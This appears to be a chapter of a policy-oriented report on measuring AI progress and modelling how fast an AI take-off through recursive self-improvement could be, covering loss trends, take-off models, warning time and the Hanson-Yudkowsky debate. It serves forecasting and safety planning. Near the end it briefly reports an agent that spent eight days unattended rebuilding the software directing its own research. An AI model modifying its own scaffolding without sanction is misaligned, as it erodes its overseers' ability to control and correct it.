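Time horizons and the ECI measure finished models. Pretraining loss measures models earlier, after they have learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. An analyst gives the model a passage and looks up the probability it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

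In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The corresponding typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

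Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to this record of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Loss would fall further in nine months at the new rate than in five years at the old one, which would put OpenAI over four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend.

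That figure is so large partly because the earlier trend was nearly flat, so dividing even a moderate gain by it gives several years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 is a far better model, but mainly because of later training. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the record. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and before GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons across that change, and its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is unlikely but possible.

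Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that when loss is held constant, the ECI scores of open-weight reasoning models rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress in these models would therefore not show up in their loss. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, though he considers it an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

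The records disagree about when the trend changed and by how much.

| Measure | Date of the change | Rate afterwards, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, best score of any developer | April or September 2024, depending on the method | 1.9 to 2.3 times |
| METR time horizon, in Epoch AI's analysis | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| WeirdML V2 | None found | Unchanged |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

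METR researchers have a tentative explanation for why the loss broke its trend in 2026 while the ECI and METR's own capability index did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. For example, a model that predicts each token better may benefit less from writing a long answer, so its final performance improves less than its loss. If they are right, pretraining really did improve in 2026, but models' capabilities have not yet improved as much.

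### Scales without equal units

Every calculation so far assumes that a step on the scale means the same amount of improvement wherever it occurs. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. A thermometer has it, because the step from 10 to 11 degrees is the same increase in temperature as the step from 20 to 21. On a mathematics exam, which lacks this property, somebody who gets six questions right is probably better at the subject than somebody who gets four, but nobody would call the first person 50% better.

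Lewis illustrates the difficulty with the two Claude models. The time horizon rose by 426 minutes, from 293 for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that single update would have been a greater advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Using a logarithmic scale avoids this absurd result, and Lewis thinks this scale may be right, because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. But the analyst is still choosing the scale. Fithian also finds that a tenfold gain is easier at some lengths than at others, so equal steps on the logarithmic scale are not equally difficult.

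The ECI has a similar weakness. The distances between its scores depend on the statistical assumption that an AI model's score on a benchmark rises with ability along an S-shaped curve, and that this curve has the same basic form for every benchmark.

The measurement scale may have changed just when progress seemed to accelerate. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do well. Lewis estimates that they are also about 1.5 times as sensitive to differences in ability as older benchmarks, so a constant rate of improvement would look faster on them. He suspects that METR's longer tasks are also more sensitive than its shorter ones. If so, the ECI and the time horizon would share a measurement error, and their agreement that progress accelerated in 2024 would not be independent confirmation. The trend on WeirdML, a single benchmark,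 is steady, which fits this explanation as well as it fits Epoch AI's. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

His objection applies to measuring jumps in years of progress. Suppose the record time horizon is 1 hour in 2025, 2 hours in 2026 and 4 hours in 2027, and then a model reaches 16 hours in 2028. An analyst who assumes steady doubling expects 8 hours in 2028 and 16 in 2029, so the model is one year early. An analyst who assumes the latest gain of 2 hours a year will continue expects 16 hours only in 2033, so the model is five years early. Converting a jump into years avoids arbitrary units, but the result still depends on the scale the analyst uses to draw the trend.

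Some findings hold even if equal differences in score don't represent equal differences in capability. The ranking of models mostly holds, since a model that does better on a wide range of tests is very probably more capable. Time gaps can also be measured. If one developer's model reaches a given score in March and a rival's reaches it in November, the rival was eight months behind on that test, however the scores are rescaled. A planner can therefore measure a developer's lead more reliably than the size of its latest advance. Forecasts of specific results can also be checked. A 12-hour horizon in February, for example, surprised people who had published forecasts for that same test. The break in OpenAI's loss trend cannot be due to new benchmarks, because the company used one fixed sample of code, but a sevenfold faster fall in loss need not mean sevenfold faster progress in anything else.

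Lewis's argument is a reason to base policy on concrete triggers, such as "the model can break into a hardened network without help", rather than on rates, such as "capabilities are improving twice as fast". Unlike a concrete trigger, a rate may lose its meaning if somebody changes the scale used to measure capabilities.

### DeepMind's case for approximate continuity

How developers plan their safety work depends on whether they expect AI capabilities to jump. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assumed approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They reasoned that large jumps are uncommon in the history of technology and that AI performance has so far improved fairly smoothly as inputs grew. If the assumption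 holds, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and find flaws before much more capable systems arrive. Progress could still be rapid, because AI itself might increase the research effort.

The scores of public models mostly support it. Epoch AI lists twelve more records after o1-mini, up to June 2026. Measured from the previous record, none was more than about two months ahead of the 14-point trend. Even o1-mini was at most about a year ahead of the older, slower trend. No record on the list resembles the jumps in AI Impacts' study that equaled a century of progress.

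OpenAI's loss record is a harder test. Cotra and Denain note that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. But the record plots loss against dates, while DeepMind assumes continuity relative to inputs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, and the test requires this. The break in the record is consistent with continuity if OpenAI's inputs rose steeply in early 2026, but it is evidence against continuity if they grew as before. The assumption also becomes impossible to refute if its defenders can afterwards attribute any surprise to extra research effort, so a fair test needs developers to record their inputs before they see the results.

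Continuous progress also offers less protection than it seems to when safety decisions depend on short forecasts, because an advance that looks minor by historical standards can still arrive before the next scheduled evaluation. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged that further development would pose low risk for the dangers it had studied, based on an aggressive extrapolation of time horizons over the next six months. But it said it could not rule out a significant break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough. Measured against the 7-month trend, Opus 4.6 came early enough to use up a six-month margin in one release, though not when measured against the 3.6-month trend.

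## Modelling how fast a take-off could be

Trends in the time horizon and the ECI show how fast AI improved while people still did much of the research. In a take-off, AI would do that research itself, so extending those trends is not enough. Forecasters instead model the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They try to estimate how much further improvement each improvement produces, which Yudkowsky saw as the deciding factor.

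### The feedback loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. A stands for algorithmic efficiency. If developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute, A has doubled. L stands for research labour. Apart from a constant that sets the units, A improves at this rate:

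rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff makes research about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find once researchers have made the easy ones.

Economists call exponents like these elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Here the rate of improvement has an elasticity of λ with respect to labour and of 1−β with respect to existing efficiency.

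With a fixed number of researchers, A can keep growing by, say, 10% a year only if each year's improvement grows in proportion to A. That requires an elasticity of exactly 1. If the elasticity is below 1, growth gradually slows. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, it is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has taken ever more researchers.

AI adds a second path. Higher efficiency raises AI's capabilities, and higher capabilities raise the rate of improvement. Elasticities along a path multiply, and separate paths add up. For example, if 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability speeds up research by 0.3%, the path through AI contributes 0.6. If the direct elasticity is 0.5, the total is 1.1. Progress then keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Their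 condition is:

direct elasticity + (efficiency to capability × capability to research) > 1

If the total is below 1, the acceleration fades. This can happen even when AI does all the research, if improvements become hard enough to find.

### A toy example

Suppose AI has taken over all research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. Each time its software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many automated researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives a rate of improvement of A^(1+λ−β). Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months, and all its numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

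| λ − β | Length of each doubling, in months | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.0, 3.2, 2.6, 2.1, 1.7 | 13.8 months |
| 0 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 20 months |
| −0.1 | 4.0, 4.3, 4.6, 4.9, 5.3 | 23.1 months |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. As in the earlier examples of shrinking doubling times, efficiency in the top row would reach infinity at a fixed date, here after about 21 months. Progress slows in the bottom row, but the company still gets its 32-fold gain in less than two years. Early on, the length of the first doubling matters more than whether the loop sustains itself.

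Many researchers use the ratio r = λ/β instead of the difference. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed at such levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. The estimates describe a period when people did the research, and nobody knows whether they would hold after automation.

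### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues quantify the loop before full automation by measuring capability with the ECI and multiplying three quantities. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

The return to research compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. They estimate how capability responds to efficiency from data on training compute. Multiplying a model's training compute by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e) raises its ECI by about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in efficiency does the same. They have almost no evidence on how much one more ECI point raises research productivity, so they calculate how large the effect would have to be to reach the threshold. It would have to be about 15%, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. Claude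 Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

Their rough estimate of the real figure is 9%. It takes as its baseline Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

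The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Research output also rises by less than engineers' speed-up, since research needs experiments as well as code. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest figure may be higher. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first eight points and to four times that starting level over the next eight. Each of the later points would then have added 13%, which is close to the threshold.

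The threshold is also uncertain. The estimate that efficiency triples each year dates from 2024 and covers only pretraining. Another estimate, for the whole process of building a model, is tenfold. In the same formula, that would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. But the threshold could also be higher, because the return to research is lower if total research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. No company publishes how it divides its research budget between staff, experiments and running AI, so outsiders cannot determine how fast total effort has grown. In a METR note, two of the economists behind the calibration call it "very loose" and a first draft, and add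 that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Two conditions instead of one

A single score for capability can hide a bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. If only one of these improves, progress eventually stalls. A company might run a billion copies of an AI that can do 80% of research tasks but would still have to wait for people to do the rest. If its AI could do nearly every task but never became more efficient, the company would have a fixed number of automated researchers facing ever harder problems.

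Tadepalli calculates one return for the efficiency of AI systems on fixed tasks and another for the share of tasks they can do, and requires both to be above 1. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. For the share of tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's tasks. If research work is spread across task lengths as METR's tasks are, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from extra compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45.

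Both figures have wide ranges, so Tadepalli ran a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 200,000 times with each uncertain input drawn at random from a plausible range. In 49% of runs, both returns were above 1 and the result was a software intelligence explosion, which is self-sustaining acceleration from better algorithms alone on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of such an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

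The simulation is more useful for deciding what to measure. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest growth in efficiency, and in none of the slowest fifth. Knowing this growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues are most uncertain about a different link, the effect of more capable models on research. A government that can demand only a few figures from developers should ask for both. Tadepalli's model leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments, which is one of the main points of dispute about take-off.

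### From conditions to durations

In 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave an early estimate of how long a take-off would last. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected superintelligence to follow within another year.

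The three-year estimate depends largely on a guess about effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson thought the more advanced AI might need between ten and a billion times as much as the less advanced one, most likely about 10,000 times. The last step is short because a developer with enough chips to train such an AI could run a huge number of copies. In one rough calculation, 100 million copies double the efficiency of AI software in about a month. The explosion does not happen if the copies interfere with each other's work badly enough, or if a few tasks that AI cannot do delay everything else. Davidson's date for human-level AI, about 2043, rested partly on his assumption that heavy investment in AI would start around 2034, which soon proved far too late.

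#### Forethought's model

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden begin at a later point, when AI can do all of a company's AI research. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, each as able as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed. They use the equation above with an extra term for experiments, and four uncertain inputs:

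| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress at the start | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of doubling the number of researchers (as an exponent) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

They estimate a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress will fit into one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years will.

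The 60% estimate depends mostly on the starting speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently produced half of all AI progress, so three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The median starting speed-up is eight times, which is enough without further acceleration. With median inputs, the first doubling of software takes about 11 days instead of the recent three months. The feedback adds little at first, making the next doubling only about 3% shorter. Ten years of progress in one year is much harder, because software would have to improve 20 times as fast on average. That usually requires both a high r and distant limits.

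Neither of these inputs has firm support. For the starting speed-up, Davidson and Houlden collected estimates of 5 to 28 times for AI of roughly this ability, partly from a survey of only five researchers. They chose a lower median to be cautious. For r, they started with 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. They raised it to 4 because better software also makes AI smarter, then lowered it in three steps to 1.2, mainly because compute would stop growing and improvements would become harder to find. A slightly larger correction at any step would have put the median below 1.

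The limits of software are the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning and then guess how much better than the brain a learning system could be. In the model, r falls with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so every acceleration eventually ends.

#### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind AI 2027, covers a longer period in three stages. In the first, AI learns to replace all of a project's programmers. In the second, it acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research. In the third, AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, which the group defines as leading the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as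 they lead the median professional.

With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that the second and third stages together take less than a year, and a 43% chance that they take less than three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. A take-off as defined earlier begins only near the end of the second stage, so the chance that it lasts less than a year must be at least Lifland's 30%.

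Research taste, or judgment about research, drives these results. Once AI writes all the code, a shortage of compute for experiments holds the project back. Further gains in coding then add little, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. In the median case, taste alone can't sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time. Which outcome occurs depends on how quickly AI's taste improves. The group estimated this from how fast AI has passed through the human range at other skills, though nobody knows whether taste will follow the same pattern.

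The AI Futures Project, unlike Forethought, models compute as continuing to grow, so a take-off can continue even if software progress alone could not sustain it. In August 2026 the project moved its forecast dates slightly earlier.

#### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Changing just one of them, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a version with eight parameters that does not use time horizons. He assumed that AI never automates quite all of the research and that people must do the remaining tasks. If f is the share of tasks that AI can do, people concentrate on the other 1−f, and effective research labour grows by a factor of 1/(1−f). Automating half of the tasks doubles it, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

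Kwa gives labour a small exponent and compute a larger one, so research speeds up by much less than labour grows. With a labour exponent of 0.2, which is within his range, 100 times the labour makes research only about 2.5 times as fast. Much of the remaining speed-up comes from growth in compute, which he sets at 2.6-fold a year until 2029.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. It depends mainly on how quickly improvements become harder to find and on how much more capable AI must become to take over additional tasks. He calls his inputs educated guesses, and testing the model on earlier years would hardly help, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. The model doesn't cover what happens after research is automated. Its main lesson for scenario writers is that the world can change enormously without self-sustaining acceleration. In most of his simulations, research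 output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035, even though efficiency grows more slowly than exponentially.

These models cannot settle how long a take-off would last, partly because they measure different periods.

| Model | Starting point | End point | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of jobs | AI can do all jobs, then superintelligence | Grows |
| Forethought | AI does all AI research | Fixed periods, such as one year | Fixed |
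| AI Futures Project | AI replaces a project's programmers | Superintelligence | Grows |
| Kwa | AI can do a quarter to half of AI research tasks | AI can do 99% of them | Grows |

The "three years" from Davidson's model and the "one year" from Forethought's do not conflict, because much of Davidson's three years comes before Forethought's starting point.

### Turning a model into a scenario

A simulation produces thousands of possible courses, but a scenario follows only one, with dates. The planner can group the courses and write a scenario for each group. Lifland, for example, estimates a 30% chance that AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, a 30% chance that it takes one to three years, and a 40% chance that it takes longer or never happens. These are one forecaster's judgments, but they are a reason to write more than one scenario and to give the slow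 one as much care as the fast one.

Planners should take dates and durations from the same simulation runs, because combining the median date with the median duration would miss the connection between them. In the AI Futures Model, take-offs that start early tend to be fast. Doublings shorten at least as sharply as in AI 2027 in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs in which AI surpasses human programmers in 2027. The connection is not certain, though, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the model, suspects that a late take-off might be extremely fast because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

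The planner also has to express efficiency gains as abilities a minister would recognise. On the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, a 32-fold gain in efficiency adds about 22 ECI points, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The real gain on a fixed stock of chips might be smaller, because some algorithmic improvements work well only in very large training runs.

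#### Warning time

Warning time runs from the first reliable sign of acceleration to the moment when a measure must be in force. Suppose that AI takes over all research at a company on 1 January 2029, and that its models become dangerous once software is 32 times as efficient. Officials can first compare two doublings when the second one ends, and the company's figures reach them two months later. The three cases of the toy example then look like this:

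| Case | Officials can compare two doublings | Models become dangerous | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (λ−β = 0.3) | After 9.2 months | Late February 2030 | 4.5 months |
| Steady (λ−β = 0) | After 10 months | September 2030 | 10 months |
| Slowing (λ−β = −0.1) | After 10.3 months | Early December 2030 | 12.8 months |

The second doubling is only about a month shorter in the accelerating case than in the slowing one, and measurement error could easily hide that difference. Yet the warning times differ by more than eight months. A government that needs six months to put a measure in place would be too late in the accelerating case if it waited for this comparison. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence comes in. They also want companies to report on automated research, because outsiders may see nothing while a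 company uses its new models only internally.

Better reporting will not always show when the loop has started to sustain itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds that an AI research system can cross this threshold before anyone can see an acceleration, and that a system can progress rapidly without crossing it. More money and chips, for example, can speed up research without strengthening the feedback. Companies that learn from each other can also form a self-sustaining loop together even if none has one alone, so a regulator that checks each company separately could miss it.

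Burtsev's model can also be used to check the fastest scenarios. An improvement strengthens later research only after a company has built it into a new model. If each gain produces 1.5 times as much further gain and a development cycle takes six months, the effect grows by at most half every six months, however fast the research is in between. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. At most four such runs could therefore fit, one after another, into the 13.8 months of the accelerating case above. A writer who wants ten new generations of models in that time would need to explain how the company shortened its training runs or improved existing models without retraining them.

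#### When the acceleration fizzles out

At least one scenario should contain an acceleration that ends by itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. AI might improve only one of two processes that a training run needs. If each uses half of the computing power, even reducing one's use to zero would only double overall efficiency. Some methods also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast. There is some evidence that AI runs out of easy gains. In a test of speeding up a small language model's training, AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than that of human researchers.

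Progress might also remain narrow. AI could become very good at work that a computer can check, such as optimising code and proving theorems, while improving much more slowly at messier work. The planner would then write a scenario with sudden advances in software and mathematics but little change in hospitals or factories.

The toy example produces a fizzle if λ−β starts at 0.3, as in the accelerating case, but falls by 0.1 with each doubling. The doublings then take 4.0, 3.2, 2.8, 2.6, 2.6, 2.8, 3.2 and 4.0 months. After about 25 months the pace is back where it started, but the software is 256 times as efficient. It passes the danger point of 32 times its starting efficiency in April 2030, less than two months later than in the accelerating case. The first two doublings are identical in both cases, so officials could not tell the cases apart from those alone.

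A government could therefore be right that the acceleration will end and still face the dangerous models almost as soon as if it continued. If the acceleration fizzles, progress later slows enough for officials to revise rules and test defences between generations of models. But they could also mistake the slowdown for the end of the danger, even though more chips or a new method might start another acceleration.

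## Weighing the arguments for and against a fast take-off

Models of take-off give wide ranges partly because nobody knows how many automated researchers could usefully work at once, or whether a shortage of chips would hold them back. People argued about the speed of take-off long before these models existed, and some of their early predictions have since proved right or wrong.

### The dispute since 2008

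*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an argument that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began on a blog in 2008. Hanson, an economist, expected AI to change the world the way industry had. Many people would improve many technologies over decades, and nobody could name the moment it happened. Yudkowsky expected one system to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours.

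*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argued that a slow take-off would require a coincidence in which improvements became harder to find at almost exactly the rate at which the AI became better at finding them. Otherwise progress would either stop or explode. One reader objected that somebody who could not put numbers on these rates should say "I don't know" instead of ruling out anything in between. The toy example in the previous section supports this objection, since quite different assumptions all produced five doublings in 14 to 23 months.

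Hanson (2023) kept to his view in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, writing that very abrupt advances, advances that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A sudden take-off in a single project would combine all three. But their probabilities can't simply be multiplied, because an AI's self-improvement would probably be both abrupt and broad.

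In 2018, Paul Christiano argued for gradual change on the grounds that engineers can usually build a somewhat worse version of a technology earlier, and that this version is nearly as useful. AI that doubles world output in four years should therefore come before AI that doubles it in one. AI Impacts searched history for exceptions, periods when output doubled without first having doubled over a span four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, a period for which estimates of output are very rough. Despite his argument, Christiano gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

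Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from Astral Codex Ten, recounts his argument that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. AI might likewise gain little from several enlargements and then an enormous amount from one more. Christiano replied that evolution left easy improvements unused because it was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies look for anything that makes their products more useful. This is a good answer for abilities that companies measure and sell, but a weaker one for abilities that nobody is deliberately training. Christiano himself says that such features of a technology often change rapidly.

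Christiano expected self-improvement to start weakly and build up, whereas Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but grows without limit at 1.001. At 0.999, one neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction ends. At 1.001, however, the number of neutrons grows by only 0.1% per generation and takes almost 700 generations to double. A bomb goes through that many in a tiny fraction of a second, but a company that needed six months for each generation of models would take more than three centuries. A sudden explosion therefore requires a factor that rises well above 1 or much shorter generations.

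### Early predictions and what happened

| Prediction | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AIs will be uploaded human brains | Hanson | Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading |
| A small group will probably build the first real AI | Yudkowsky | Very large projects build the best systems |
| Fast gains will depend on self-improvement | Yudkowsky | Simple designs gained general abilities from more computing power, as he has acknowledged |
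| Heavy investment in AI will make sudden jumps rarer | Christiano | Investment is now enormous, and most benchmark records since late 2024 have been close to the trend |
| AI will win the International Mathematical Olympiad early | Yudkowsky gave this higher odds than Christiano | Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard in 2025 |

The Olympiad result favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because the two men's odds were not far apart. He also thinks the surprising power of simple designs supports his view, since it means capabilities can rise quickly even before AI improves itself. Neither point settles the main question. Christiano expects steady growth, and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until shortly before a catastrophe, so the same data fit both views until very late. Christiano's own test is still unresolved, because world output took about 25 years to double when they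 debated and has not come close to doubling in four years.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

People who expect a fast take-off can point to a feedback loop that is already running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day to its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value.

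Kwa (2026) calculated what an eightfold increase in code implies about a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, output in a standard economic model rises to 2.8 times its previous level (the square root of eight). The result hardly depends on whether extra code can replace other kinds of work. If it can't, researchers will have moved hours out of coding, so AI must have made each remaining coding hour far more productive to yield eight times the code. If it can, they will have spent more hours coding, so a smaller gain per hour explains the same increase.

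Kwa's best estimate is about 2.5 times, because AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code. If AI also uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, the estimate falls to around 2. Researchers may also be writing code that is fun to produce but barely useful. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's analysis.

Even if each researcher at Anthropic is 2.5 times as productive, AI progress there would not be 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed-up in progress equals the speed-up in labour raised to the power of 0.55. By this rule, a 2.5-fold gain per researcher makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold gain. This is compatible with METR's October estimate that the company's pace had roughly doubled.

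Self-reports give higher figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was a fourfold gain in output. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Speed and value differ partly because, as *My picture of the present in AI* explains, people move towards tasks that AI does well, including less valuable ones. Asking how long their present work would take without AI therefore overstates the benefit.

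Controlled trials would be more reliable, but they have become hard to run. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) started a larger trial that August but later judged its data unreliable because more and more developers were refusing to take part, not wanting to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so the trial probably understates the gain.

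The remaining gap between AI models and human researchers is in judgment. Anthropic examined 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen badly, and another Claude model, acting as judge, preferred the next step suggested by Anthropic's best model 64% of the time. In 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. There are also early attempts to have AI systems improve themselves. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an agent from the company Weco that spent eight days unattended rebuilding the software that directs its own research. Weco called this evidence of recursive self-improvement, but improving the software around a model does not necessarily improve the model.

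### Discoveries in the public record

If AI makes researchers much more productive, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) searched public records for changes around January 2026 and found very different results in three fields.

The discovery of security flaws has sped up sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has grown much more slowly, though attackers often begin exploiting a flaw months or years after its discovery.

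Mathematics has probably sped up too. Monthly preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July. Because a count of papers does not measure their worth, METR also checked five established lists of open problems. AI had helped solve three of these problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's list for the 21st century, and one part of another problem. METR called this weak evidence, because the lists are short and solutions are rare. Its count predates November, when AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of the lists.

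Progress in algorithms, the field that matters most for take-off, showed no clear acceleration in any of seven records. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has steadily gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI's five contributions accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop, but it only covers the period up to August, and METR thinks it plausible that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret.

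Some sceptics expect AI's gains to stay limited to work that a computer can check. Its gains in finding security flaws and writing proofs fit this view. But a computer can also check whether a program runs faster, so easy checking can't be the whole explanation. METR suggests that people may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, or that some problems suit AI better.

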